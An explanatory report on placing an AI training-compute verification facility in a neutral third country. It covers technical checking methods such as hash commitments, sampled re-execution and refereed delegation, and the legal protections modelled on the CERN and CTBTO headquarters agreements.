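# Hosting the computer that checks AI training claims in a neutral third country: legal status, seizure and host-state pressure

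## Why rival states might put the referee in a third country

A neutral verification site is a proposed facility in a third country where two rival states could check each other's claims about how they trained their AI systems. Training is the calculation that sets a model's weights, the numbers its behaviour depends on. The largest training runs occupy thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Because more computation has generally produced more capable models, researchers have suggested that states could agree to cap it, and each state would then want to know whether the other was keeping to the cap. As far as public sources show, nobody has built such a site. There is a small technical literature on checking AI training and, separately, a long legal practice of placing sensitive premises on foreign soil.

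### A dispute over one training run

Suppose states A and B have agreed to train no model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. (The numbers here are invented.) State A declares a run of 8 × 10^25 operations, which is under the limit. State B has studied satellite pictures of the data centre, estimated its electricity use, and thinks the true figure was 2 × 10^26. State A could settle the matter by handing over its code, training data and weights, but those are what it least wants B to have.

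In the literature on AI verification, A is the prover, which makes a claim about how its chips were used, and B is the verifier, which wants the claim checked. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) defines the verifier broadly enough to include an international agency, but here it means the rival state. Under a reciprocal agreement, each state would be both prover and verifier, since B would also have training runs to declare.

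*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out much of the basic method. It assumes that the prover, A, will cheat if it can still appear compliant. The method makes cheating harder by requiring A to give B commitments. A commitment is a short fingerprint of a file, computed by a mathematical procedure called a hash function. Nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same fingerprint, so A can give B the fingerprint now and keep the file secret, but can't swap the file later without B noticing. A's chips save snapshots of the weights at random moments, and A reports hashes of those snapshots and of a "training transcript", which consists of the settings, the data in the order of use, and a series of intermediate weights.

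The verifier checks the run by re-execution, which means running part of the declared work again. Repeating all of it would take as much computation as the original run, so the verifier picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints in the transcript. For each pair, a computer starts from the earlier checkpoint, processes the declared data, and compares its result with the later checkpoint. The two need only match approximately, because small hardware effects make even honest repetitions differ. If the sampled stretches match, B can tell from the length of the transcript how much computation the run used.

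State A might get around this by splitting one run of 2 × 10^26 operations into three declared runs, each starting where the last one stopped and each below the limit. To prevent this, Shavit proposes that every run start from random weights generated from a short declared number, so that B can confirm a fresh start. He acknowledges that other researchers had already fooled earlier versions of the re-execution check, and he leaves a provably secure version as an open problem. Re-execution also covers only the chips that B knows about. To find hidden ones, B would need inspections and a record of who bought which chips, regardless of which country hosted the checking computer.

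Re-execution requires A's real data, so the two states need a computer that A trusts not to leak the data and B trusts to calculate correctly. Shavit calls this a trusted cluster, a set of chips with no connection to the outside world ("air-gapped") and no lasting storage. A brings in its data. The cluster then confirms that the data match the earlier hashes, runs the test, and outputs only whether A passed.

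A referee, meaning an agreed program and the hardware it runs on, would reduce the work further. If two computers run the same program from the same starting point and reach different results, there is a first step at which their records differ. The parties can find that step by comparing commitments. Both sides accept everything before it, so the referee has to recompute only that step to show which record is wrong. The referee can therefore be far smaller than the machine that trained the model.

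### What goes wrong on a rival's soil

The machine has to be housed somewhere, whatever its size. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, lists what a state can do to a facility on its own territory even when someone else runs it: seize it by force, limit which equipment and people reach it, and monitor the signals that come out.

If the machine is in state A, the prover, state B has reason to doubt every favourable result. A's technicians could secretly replace a component so that the machine always reports a pass. Chips have built-in ways to show which software they are running, but as Shavit notes, hardware specialists generally accept that an attacker with unlimited physical access can defeat them. Such attacks tend to leave physical damage that a later inspection could find, but A can keep inspectors out by refusing them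 visas. It can also hold a spare part at customs, or cut the electricity before a check it wants to avoid and claim the grid failed.

If the machine is in state B instead, A has reason to worry. B's security services could search the building and copy A's weights, or tamper with the machine so that it reports a failure and gives B a pretext for leaving the agreement. One side may have more to lose than the other. Harack and colleagues say the prover clearly does when a highly sensitive military model has to pass a fairly generic rule. But the verifier may have secrets too. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, points out that a test of whether a model understands biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and that a prover who saw the questions beforehand could train its model to pass the test.

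Putting one machine in each country would not obviously help, because each government would trust its own. If the results differed, the dispute would remain unresolved.

Better technology might make the computer's location irrelevant. Some newer AI chips offer "confidential computing", which lets agreed code run on private data without showing the data to the other party. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have demonstrated the approach on private data from more than one organisation. Harack thinks it is probably good enough for commercial models, but he would not rely on it against a determined attempt by the United States or China, because its designers did not have such opponents in mind. Zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove a statement without revealing the data behind it, would remove most of the need for a shared machine.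 Harack and colleagues consider that they currently require far too much computation to use at scale. If that changed, much of the case for a neutral site would disappear.

### The host state and its promises

A third country that takes the machine becomes the host state, as Switzerland is for the United Nations office in Geneva. Swiss police patrol the streets outside that office, and diplomats who fly in for a meeting cross a Swiss border. A host has the same physical powers over a verification site that A or B would have had, but if the parties have chosen well, it has no strong reason to use them. Since motives can change, the parties would also want legal promises, and they would need to distinguish three of them.

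Inviolability means that the host's officials may not enter the premises, or search or take the archives, without consent. If police are chasing a thief who climbs over an embassy wall, they have to stop and ask the ambassador for permission to follow. At a verification site, the same rule would keep the host's police, tax inspectors and intelligence officers away from the chips.

Immunity from jurisdiction protects against being sued or tried in the host state's courts. For example, a roofer might repair an international organisation's headquarters and never get paid. If the organisation has this immunity and does not waive it, the local court must dismiss the roofer's claim, however good it is.

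Immunity from execution protects property from attachment, seizure or forced sale. If the organisation agrees to let the court hear the roofer's case and loses, a bailiff still may not tow away its cars to pay for the roof, because agreeing to the lawsuit does not waive this immunity. A site with only the first kind of immunity would be protected from lawsuits, but a creditor of A or B could still try to seize its valuable chips.

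### How the idea of a neutral site developed

Early writing uses "neutral" loosely. Shavit suggests that provers who do not want foreign inspectors in their data centres could send chips to a "neutral inspection site". He also suggests that a trusted third party could maintain a neutral cluster for checking training claims, or that the prover and verifier could oversee it jointly if no such party exists. In a footnote, he concedes that keeping such clusters compatible with the prover's hardware may be quite difficult, and suggests that verification methods that avoid retraining could use a simpler cluster. He names no country for either facility and does not discuss legal status.

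Scher and Thiergart suggest reading their report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), as an answer to how the United States and China could check each other. They mention new construction in a neutral country only in passing. They call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" and say its development would have to begin early. Most of the verification methods they survey would need years of research before they could be used.

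Harack and colleagues give the fullest treatment, describing a "neutral mutually verified data center" in a country not strongly aligned with either the prover or the verifier. A third state or an international institution would control it, while the prover and verifier would both monitor the hardware and share physical control, so that in normal operation nothing went in or out unless both agreed. Because each side might fear a raid, each might keep the right to wipe or even destroy every device in the building that can hold data. Harack and colleagues tentatively conclude that a neutral state might be one of the best places for such a facility, and that construction could plausibly start at once. They also acknowledge that the security problems have no publicly known robust solution, and they treat the feasibility of neutral data centres as a major crux for AI verification as a whole.

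A country that hosted the only neutral data centre might have some power over the parties, because it could threaten to shut the site down unless they made concessions. Harack and colleagues suggest using sites in several countries to guard against this threat. That suggestion casts some doubt on their argument that there is little reason to think a neutral data centre would give its host much diplomatic or military power, apart from the sensitive information inside.

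The idea has since reached a wider audience but has not become much more concrete. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists that does not state a UN position, lists neutral data centres, "jointly built and physically secured by parties", as one option among several. The brief describes verification hardware built into the chips as especially attractive when the parties cannot find a third party they all trust. Expert estimates for that alternative range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible, so states can't rely on it either. In April 2026 Harack restated the case for a "secure neutral data center" and wrote that a more complete verification system would take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking. Hardware that both sides could trust is still at an early stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster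 I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a conference paper on monitoring the traffic between a cluster and the outside world, offers only a schematic design for its monitoring device.

These works are mostly technical studies and contain almost nothing about law. Harack and colleagues observe that states usually defend their own embassies, and that a verification site could be under similar local control. But an embassy is protected mainly by the host's treaty duty to stay out, and less by its guards. The report does not cover the politics of location or take a position on whether an international institution should run the system. Any account of the site's legal position therefore has to come from treaties and cases about other things.

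Neither the United States nor China is publicly on record as proposing a site for a computer that would check the other's training runs, and their talks on AI have been far more limited than that. They held their first official talks on AI risk in Switzerland in 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser at the time of the talks, told the paper that Beijing tends to see any American proposal for limits as "a trap". In September 2026 the two governments agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, in parallel statements that ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces. Experts in VOA's *US, China plan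 AI incident channel* expected a mechanism for incident notification but not talks on comprehensive AI governance. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of prompt warnings and of exchanging practices for testing models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state agency Sputnik.

### Three legal forms

If rival states did propose a site in a third country, they could draw on three existing models, though nobody has yet applied any of them to an AI referee. The site could belong to an international body, and a treaty called a headquarters agreement would set that body's legal status in the host state. It could be a foreign enclave with a single purpose, like Camp Zeist in the Netherlands, where a Scottish court tried two Libyans for the 1988 Lockerbie bombing. Or it could be a data embassy, where a state keeps servers in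 another country under protection like an embassy's, as Estonia does in Luxembourg.

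## What the site would compute, and what secrets would cross the border

The choice among these legal forms depends on what the verification site holds. A room with a list of hashes and one ordinary computer needs much less protection than a building with a copy of a rival's best AI model. Researchers have sketched designs at both ends of that range.

### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes the most detailed procedure for a referee in AI training. It is designed for a customer who rents computing power from companies it does not trust. The customer pays two companies to run the same training program and compares the results. If they differ, a referee, which can be the customer's own modest computer, works out which result to reject. Cryptographers call this refereed delegation. The customer gets the correct result as long as at least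 one company is honest.

Suppose states A and B replace the two companies and, for the moment, both may see the program. Each starts from the same weights and processes the same data in the same order for one million steps. In each step, the chips process a batch of data and adjust the weights. Each state saves 100 evenly spaced checkpoints and sends the referee a hash of each. Their final hashes differ.

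To find the first step where the two states' results differ, the referee compares their lists. They agree at checkpoint 37 and differ at checkpoint 38, so the first disagreement lies in the 10,000 steps between. Both states re-run that stretch and send 100 hashes from inside it, which narrows the search to 100 steps. A third list identifies the single step. The original method, which Canetti, Riva and Rothblum published in 2013, uses bisection, halving the interval each round, and would take 20 rounds for a million steps. Arun and colleagues prefer longer lists and fewer rounds because hashes are so short. The two parties have to repeat some of the training during the search, about 1% with 100 checkpoints a round and under 6% with 20.

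The referee then looks for the first operation in the disputed training step on which the two states differ. A training step is a long series of operations, mostly matrix multiplications, in a fixed order. Both states re-run the step and hash the inputs and outputs of every operation, and the referee goes down the two lists of hashes to the first entry that differs. Neither state can change its entries at this stage, because it had to compute its earlier checkpoint hash from them.

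The two entries can differ in three ways:

- One state used the wrong operation. The referee can see this by looking at the agreed program.
- One state put in the wrong numbers. The referee can trace them back to an earlier entry that both states accept.
- Both states did the same operation on the same numbers and reported different answers. Only in this case does the referee calculate anything. It asks for the inputs, does the one operation, and rejects the state whose answer is wrong.

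Arun and colleagues estimate that the referee needs about a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the model, but they did not time a referee to check this. They add that the parties can keep narrowing the dispute as far as they like by breaking a large operation into smaller ones.

### Why the results must match to the last bit

A hash changes completely if one digit of the file changes. Two honest states therefore have to get exactly the same numbers, or the referee will investigate cheating that didn't happen. Shavit's check can tolerate small differences because it compares the weights themselves rather than their hashes.

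Ordinary AI chips do not guarantee this exactness, because they round as they calculate, and the order of addition can change the result. For example, a calculator that keeps only three digits would round 100 plus 0.4 back to 100, and adding another 0.4 would give 100 again. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 0.8, and then 100.8, which it would round to 101. AI chips split long sums among thousands of small processors, and different chips split them differently, so their totals can differ.

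Arun and colleagues wrote a software library called RepOps that makes every chip add numbers in the same order. With it, training a language model with one billion parameters, or weights, took 67% longer on an Nvidia A100 chip with 40 gigabytes of memory and 374% longer on a smaller Nvidia chip. A light form of additional training took 126% longer for a model with eight billion parameters. These overheads are small next to those of a cryptographic proof, which they say takes at least 10,000 times as much computing as the calculation it proves. But state A's original training would have to run this way too, not just the check. At the lowest of these overheads, a 100-day training run would take 167 days.

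The tests also differed greatly from a large training run. Each used a single chip and 32-bit numbers, while developers now spread training over many chips and commonly use shorter numbers to save memory. Arun and colleagues think the same principle would extend to many chips, but leave that to future work. The benchmarks covered only Nvidia chips, so they do not show that an American and a Chinese design would produce the same results.

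Another approach is to let A's chips add numbers in any order, record the details that determine the order, and have the checking computer reproduce it. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya reports doing this for a model with four billion parameters. This approach would shift most of the extra work from the prover's training run to the check. However, the demonstration ran a finished model rather than training one, and the software was not built for speed.

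### Where the second run would happen

The referee can be small only because two other computers have already done most of the computation. Rival states can't easily arrange that, because B would need A's code, data and starting weights to do the second run itself, and would end up with a copy of A's model. Arun and colleagues also assume that the referee has the training data. A commercial customer can supply its own data, but A will not give its data to a computer that B controls alone.

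The second run therefore has to take place on a trusted cluster. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes dividing control of the cluster between A and B. B would supply, guard and operate the chips. A would control an outer room, where its staff would search people as they left and block stray wires and radio signals, so that only the agreed answer got out. States would still have to build such clusters, which the report lists as an open challenge.

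Refereed delegation also assumes that one party is honest, which may not hold for two rivals. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026) observe in *Refereed Learning* that such methods often seem to keep their guarantees when both parties are strategic and want opposite outcomes. They give supporting examples but no general proof. The observation fits A and B fairly well, since A wants to pass and B has little reason to help it cheat. If B invented a failure, the referee would expose it the same way it would expose cheating by A.

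### A site with 1,000 chips

The size of the site depends on how much of the run it repeats. As a hypothetical example, suppose A declares a run of 5 × 10^26 operations over one million steps, and the site has 1,000 chips that each do 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Each step takes 5 × 10^20 operations and the site does 4 × 10^17 a second, so it needs 1,250 seconds, or about 21 minutes, to repeat one step.

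Suppose also that the model has one trillion parameters, stored as 32-bit numbers. A common training method keeps two more numbers for every parameter, so one checkpoint takes up 12 terabytes.

| What the site repeats | Time needed | What A has to send |
|---|---|---|
| One multiplication of two matrices, each with 16,384 rows and columns | About 0.02 seconds on one chip | About 2 gigabytes |
| One training step | About 21 minutes | One checkpoint (12 terabytes) and one batch of data |
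| A random 0.1% of the steps | About 14.5 days | Up to 1,000 checkpoints, with the data for each step |
| The whole run | About 40 years | The starting weights, the code and all the data |

A site of this size could not repeat the whole training run. Finishing in 100 days would take about 145,000 chips, and the host state would have to find space and electricity for one of the world's larger AI data centres. Any substantial re-execution would have to be limited to samples of the run.

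Real runs may be larger or smaller than the one assumed here. Shavit's 2023 projections ranged from about 10^25 operations for a model with 280 billion parameters to 1.3 × 10^28 for one with ten trillion. Checking time grows in proportion to the size of the run. If A's run were ten times larger, with the same number of steps, one step would take about three and a half hours and the 0.1% sample would take 145 days. The parties would then have to add chips or check fewer steps.

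A small sample can still give B a good deal of confidence. If a fraction p of the steps is false, the chance that n random checks all miss the false ones is (1 − p)^n. Cankaya calculates that after 1,000 clean checks, the verifier can be 95% confident that no more than 0.3% of the record is false. In the example, that is 3,000 steps out of a million. If a sampled step fails, the referee can skip the search for the step and go straight to finding the operation.

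Sampling is unlikely to catch a single false step in a training record. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes "glue-ing" attacks, where a prover presents pieces of different training runs as one continuous run. State A could train a model in secret for months and then attach the result to the record of a short, legal run. Every step on either side of the join would be genuine, so checking 1,000 steps out of a million would have a one in a thousand chance of finding the join. The suggested remedy is to run tests that take little compute on the whole record, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights.

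A could also cheat by submitting "training" code that overwrites the weights with finished values hidden in the data. Repeating the run exactly would produce a perfect match, so the site would have to inspect the code too. It might also require A to use its data in a random order that A could not choose. That requirement does not work when a model generates its own training data as it learns, as happens in some reinforcement learning. Researchers have tested these defences only on a limited scale.

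Checking 0.1% of the steps cuts the computation by a factor of 1,000 but reduces the risk to A's secrets by much less, because every sampled step starts from a complete copy of the model at that stage. A copy from near the end of the run may be almost as valuable as the finished model. The site would also receive A's code and some of its data, from which a rival could learn how A trains. A site that only refereed disputes over single operations would receive only fragments, but B might start disputes just to collect them, so the parties would need to limit how many B could start.

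### Whose chips?

Moving the machine to a neutral country changes who controls the building but not who designed the chips. China would have reason to suspect chips from an American company, and the United States would have reason to suspect chips from a Chinese one. An American company might also need an export licence to ship its chips to the site.

Inspection can't establish that a chip is trustworthy. Cankaya cites an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon. They added no parts and left the layout alone, so even an electron microscope would have struggled to find the change. By his account, nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have failed with anything beyond extremely simple chips.

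He proposes replacing the mutually trusted chip with at least three small clusters that use different suppliers, hardware and software. The prover trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. All three receive the same data and do the same check, and nothing leaves the room unless their answers agree. Both sides would still have to inspect the parts that carry data between the clusters, but these can be very simple. A signal splitter, for example, can be two glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope.

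The verifier could use fast AI chips that it had not made and did not trust. It could build a simple control device that would give such a chip the inputs to a calculation, withhold the answer A had claimed, and then compare the chip's answer with A's. A doctored chip could not copy an answer it had never received, so it would have to do the calculation properly.

If the clusters disagree, there is no verdict and the parties have to investigate. Cankaya leaves open how they would do so. The search that Arun and colleagues describe could help, although neither work proposes combining the two. It could narrow a disagreement between two clusters to one operation, and then to a short piece of arithmetic that any computer could check. The parties would then hardly need to trust the referee's own chip. But the larger clusters would still hold A's secrets and would need guarding wherever they stood.

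### Keeping the evidence in the prover's data centre

Cankaya would put those clusters inside the prover's own facility. Monitoring devices called network taps, on the cables connecting A's AI chips to the outside world, would hash all traffic and send B only the hashes, while A kept the data. Later, B would choose some hashes at random, and A would have to bring the matching data into a sealed room in the same building. The three clusters would confirm that the data matched the hashes, repeat the calculation, and send out a short verdict. A's confidential data would never leave the building, even in encrypted form.

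In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, an earlier paper he co-wrote, the prover sends the chosen data to a "privacy-preserving verification facility". A third-country site could be that facility. In the working paper he still discusses a shared facility as an alternative. It would leave fewer rooms to guard, but it would need a way of moving the data that security officials on both sides accepted, and he does not have one.

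The on-site design clearly appeals to A, but it exposes B to the dangers of working on a rival's soil, since A's government controls the roads, visas and electricity. Cankaya's answer assumes, as Shavit's method does, that A will cheat only if it can still appear compliant. If A cut the power to B's equipment, the hashes would stop arriving and B would know. To cheat unnoticed, A would have to disable the equipment and also make it send convincing results. This reasoning is persuasive for a state that wants to stay in the agreement but has little force against one that is ready to leave. A foreign site would not restrain that state either, because the state could stop sending it data.

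The design is a working draft, far from complete and published to attract corrections. Its worked example follows one request to a finished model, not a training run. Monitoring training might require taps around an entire cluster, or taps that can handle the much faster connections inside it. The sealed room could be as small as three server racks, but every monitored data centre might need one. Cankaya accepts almost no leakage from these rooms, because the verifier's devices would be handling the prover's secrets and even a few escaping bits could matter. A deliberate device failure could itself leak one bit, so the parties would have to agree on how many failures to tolerate.

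Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the sealed room. Cankaya is more hopeful about them than Harack and colleagues, because a verifier needs proofs for only a sample of the work. He considers a fleet of 200,000 chips running a model with 13 billion parameters and sets aside 100 chips to produce proofs. If a day's proofs all succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the fleet's requests that day had broken the rules. Training is much harder to prove. Arun and colleagues cite a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step for a model with only 125 million parameters.

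For a state's most valuable models, the on-site design looks easier to accept than a cluster in a third country. A can't undo the copying of its weights, whereas the parties can repeat a spoiled check. A also has to consent to any arrangement, and it would give up less under the on-site design. The third country is a better option when both states bring secrets. For example, B would not want to carry test questions about biological weapons into A's data centre. A neutral cluster might also suit less sensitive models, where A would lose little from a leak and B would gain a check that A's government could not interrupt.

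### What a small neutral site could hold

Even if the provers' own data centres did all the re-execution, a small site in a third country could keep the records. Cankaya has not settled where the verifier's end of the system should be, and worries that a prover might drop hashes or verdicts before they reached it. Keeping the records at a neutral site is one possible answer, though he does not propose it.

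The register would hold the commitments. A standard hash takes 32 bytes, so one for each of the million steps in the example would fit into 32 megabytes. Network taps would produce many more hashes. If each device signed its hashes, A and B could settle most arguments about them from their own copies. A neutral register would add an agreed arrival time for each hash, and evidence that an expected hash had not arrived.

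The site could also manage the challenges. B should not be free to choose which training steps are checked, because it might always ask for the end of the run, where the weights are most valuable. A must not be able to predict the choice either. Each state could contribute a random number, and the site could combine the two to select the steps after A had submitted its commitments. The site would then log the challenge, the verdict and any equipment failure, so that both states had the same count of failures.

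The site could also house a referee for single operations, if A were willing to let fragments of its model leave the country. Without a referee, the site would hold no weights, code or training data. Its records would still be sensitive, since the number and timing of the hashes might show when A was training and roughly how much. If the host's police seized those records, A and B could largely rebuild them from their own copies. But police who raided a trusted cluster during a check might leave with a working copy of A's model, unless the machines had wiped themselves first.

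## First legal form: an international body with a headquarters agreement, as in Geneva

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has its own director and governing council, and Swiss police may not enter its grounds without permission. Two rival states could seek the same legal status for a verification site, but they would first have to create an international body to run it, because Switzerland gives this protection to institutions and the people who work for them. Without such an institution, the computer would be ordinary property under Swiss law.

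### How a body gets its legal status

Setting up an international body starts with a founding treaty. European governments created CERN in 1953 with the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research*, which made CERN a legal person, able to own equipment, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. If A and B founded a body this way, their treaty would bind only them, so Switzerland would have no obligations to the new body.

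The host's duties come from a separate treaty, the headquarters agreement. CERN signed one with Switzerland's government, the Federal Council, in June 1955. In the French text, *Accord entre le Conseil Fédéral Suisse et l'Organisation Européenne pour la Recherche Nucléaire* (1955), Switzerland recognises CERN as a legal person and agrees to keep Swiss officials off CERN's premises.

Domestic law gives the government the power to make such promises and carry them out. In Switzerland, that law is the Swiss Federal Assembly's *Federal Act on the Privileges, Immunities and Facilities and the Financial Subsidies* (2007), known as the Host State Act. The Act lets the government grant inviolable premises and archives, immunity from lawsuits and the enforcement of judgments, exemption from customs duties, and freedom of communication. Where the Act and a headquarters agreement leave a question open,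 the government relies on its past practice, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Regime of privileges and immunities*.

### Which bodies qualify, and who decides

The Host State Act lists thirteen kinds of institution that can receive privileges, from diplomatic missions to international courts. Each must be non-profit, internationally useful, active in international relations and of special interest to Switzerland. A cloud computing company could not qualify. A research charity could not either, because the Act excludes international non-governmental organisations from immunities, although they can receive money.

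States A and B could found a full intergovernmental organisation, as CERN's members did. The Act also has a lighter category for "secretariats or other bodies" that a treaty sets up and assigns tasks in carrying it out. A few articles in an AI agreement could create a small verification office in this category, for which the Act sets no minimum number of member states. An arbitration tribunal can also qualify if the parties show a particular need to meet in Switzerland. A tribunal might suit a referee that sits only when a dispute arises, but it is less suited to a register that receives hashes every day.

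The Federal Council decides whether to grant privileges and sets their extent case by case. For anything lasting a year or more, it must first consult the canton (Swiss region) where the body will have its seat, and the neighbouring cantons. In 1955 CERN's agreement went to parliament for approval. The Act now authorises the Federal Council to conclude such treaties itself, although parliament keeps control of the budget. The Council can also offer interest-free building loans repayable over 50 years and order extra police protection. If it finds that a body is abusing its privileges, it can withdraw them or cancel the agreement.

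### Premises, archives and property

Switzerland has headquarters agreements with bodies as different as CERN and the Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks. If the new body copied the CERN agreement word for word, it would be running its servers under a text older than almost all computing. It therefore helps to compare that text with the agreement Austria reached in 1997 with the CTBTO, the commission preparing for a worldwide ban on nuclear tests. The CTBTO publishes it as *Agreement between the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Organization*.

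Under Article 3 of the CERN agreement, no Swiss official may enter the organisation's land or buildings without the express consent of the director-general or an authorised representative. This protection covers only the organisation's own premises, so a separate building would be safer for the new body than a locked cage rented in a commercial data centre. The cage might count as its premises, but the generators and cooling plant would belong to a company that the police could search in the ordinary way.

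Article 4 protects the archives and "all documents" that belong to CERN or are in its possession, but it does not define a document. A hard disk full of hashes is a fairly clear modern equivalent of a filing cabinet. Data in a chip's working memory are harder to classify, because they vanish when the power goes off and nobody keeps them as a record. In Shavit's design, a trusted cluster has no lasting storage, so during a check it would hold A's weights only in working memory, where their legal status is least certain.

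There is a good argument that Article 4 would cover A's weights anyway. It extends to documents in CERN's possession, whoever owns them, and its purpose is to let the organisation work without interference. The Austrian agreement protects the archives, records and documents "of the Commission", wherever they are. That wording leaves more room to argue that A's weights were held only temporarily and did not belong to the organisation. A new agreement could settle the matter in one sentence by defining archives to include data in any form, even in temporary memory, regardless of who owns it.

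Article 6 of the CERN agreement also protects the organisation's property from search, requisition, confiscation and any other interference by a public authority. An official who plugged a device into a server to copy its memory would be interfering with the server, whatever the legal status of the data. But Article 6 would not clearly apply if A and B kept ownership of their chips and only lent them to the organisation. The Austrian agreement is better on this point because it protects the seat and the "other property thereon", which seems to include equipment that belongs to somebody else.

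### Inspections, imports and communications

Fire inspectors have a stronger case for entering than police do, since a fire in a data centre can spread to neighbouring buildings. In Vienna, Austrian fire regulations apply inside the CTBTO's premises, but inspectors still need the consent of its head, the executive secretary, for a routine visit. In a fire or a life-threatening emergency, they may presume consent, but they must leave as soon as the executive secretary asks.

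Article 3 of the CERN agreement has no such exception. CERN's site crosses the French border, and Switzerland, France and CERN deal with emergencies in separate treaties. One is the agreement between the Swiss Federal Council, the Government of the French Republic and CERN on mutual assistance in emergency operations. At a verification site, a real fire could bring a dozen strangers past the racks, and officials could invent an emergency to get in. The parties might want the machines to wipe their memory before the doors opened, although this would lose the check in progress.

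The host may also want to know whether the equipment disturbs local radio. Austria allows the CTBTO to install computers and satellite links of its choice if they meet the essential conditions of Austrian standards, and the CTBTO must tell the government which frequencies it uses. The agreement gives Austria no right to enter and take measurements. Austrian engineers could still measure from the street, and the stray signals from a working chip can reveal something about its calculations. Neither agreement forbids the host from picking up such signals. The site would have to rely on metal shielding, and the parties could add a ban to their own agreement.

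On imports, the CERN agreement refers to a Swiss customs regulation for international organisations. Austria's terms for the CTBTO are more explicit. The CTBTO may buy from any supplier and may bring in and take out whatever equipment it considers necessary, "without restrictions". Such terms would prevent the host from holding a spare part at the border. A chip that requires an American export licence would still need one, because Austria can waive only its own controls.

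The rules on communications have changed most since 1955. Article 11 of the CERN agreement bans censorship of CERN's official communications but does not mention interception. Article 14 gives the right to use codes and sealed bags to the delegates of member states, but not to CERN itself. The CTBTO's agreement in Vienna bans both interception and censorship, expressly covers computer-based communications, and allows the CTBTO to encrypt its messages. A site that received hashes from A's data centres all day would need the Vienna wording.

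The computer would also need electricity. Under the CTBTO's headquarters agreement, the Austrian authorities must help to keep the power on, and in a shortage they must treat the CTBTO's needs as equal to those of essential government agencies. The CERN agreement has no comparable article. However, the CTBTO must let utility workers in, on request, to inspect and repair pipes and cables. The parties to an AI agreement would probably want an escort from each side to accompany these workers.

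### Staff and waiver

Site staff from A and B would need to get into Switzerland even during a crisis. Article 12 of the CERN agreement obliges the Swiss authorities to ease entry for CERN's staff, for anyone CERN invites, and for the representatives of its member states, regardless of Switzerland's relations with those states. Staff and experts are also immune from legal proceedings over what they do in their work. If a technician rejected A's training record and A's developer sued him for damages in Geneva, the court would have to dismiss the case.

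Swiss employees are in a weaker position. CERN and the government agree on a short list of those exempt from military service, and if the army mobilises, CERN can only request deferment for the others. A site that depended on Swiss engineers could therefore lose them during an emergency it was meant to survive.

CERN's governing council, or someone it appoints, can waive the organisation's immunity from legal action. The director-general can waive a staff member's immunity, and must do so when the immunity obstructs justice and waiving it would not harm CERN. Neither agreement would let a creditor seize the servers merely because the organisation had agreed to be sued. The Austrian agreement rules this out expressly, and the CERN agreement covers seizure in a separate paragraph with no provision for waiver.

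The power to consent to entry is the more dangerous one at a verification site, because the director-general can use it alone. State A would not want the security of its weights to depend on one official's judgement or resistance to threats. The new body's founding treaty could require approval from both A's and B's representatives before anyone could enter. The same rule could apply to waivers of immunity, because in an ordinary organisation a majority of members might vote to waive an immunity that protected A's data more than anyone else's.

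### The host's security reservation

Article 26 of the CERN agreement is the biggest weakness for A and B. Under its first paragraph, nothing in the agreement affects the Federal Council's right to take "all useful precautions" for Switzerland's security. If the Council uses this right, it must contact CERN as quickly as circumstances allow and agree on measures to protect CERN's interests, but that contact could come after the police had gone in.

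In practice, Article 26 has served a milder purpose. CERN's tripartite agreement with France and Switzerland on radiation protection and the safety of its facilities cites the article in its preamble, so Switzerland has addressed a safety concern by treaty at least once. But a physics laboratory has given Switzerland little reason to do anything harsher, and a government under threat might treat a building that held a rival power's best AI model quite differently. The Austrian agreement has no general reservation of this kind, so A and B could cite it as a precedent when asking Switzerland to drop its own. If Switzerland refused, they could ask for enough advance notice to erase the machines.

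A dispute over such an entry would go to three arbitrators. Under both agreements, the host and the organisation choose one each, and the president of the International Court of Justice picks the chair if there is no agreement on one. A and B could not bring the case themselves because they are not parties to the headquarters agreement. Under the Austrian timetable, a reluctant side can take six months to name its arbitrator, and choosing a chair can take another three. An award two years later might produce an apology or compensation, but a rival would still know what it had copied.

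Ending the agreement is easier in Geneva than in Vienna. Either CERN or Switzerland can ask to revise their agreement and, if talks fail, withdraw with two years' notice. That would be long enough to move the servers if A and B could agree on another country. Austria has no right to withdraw on notice from its agreement with the CTBTO, which ends by mutual consent, if the CTBTO moves away, or when the permanent test-ban organisation replaces the present commission.

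### The International Data Centre in Vienna

That commission runs the closest working example of an international computer centre that processes evidence about rival states. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, opened for signature in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. Its protocol, reprinted in CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* (2023), sets out the functions of an International Data Centre. The centre receives measurements of earthquakes, sound waves in the sea and air, and radioactive particles from stations around the world. By the end of 2025, 293 of the planned 321 stations had been certified, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

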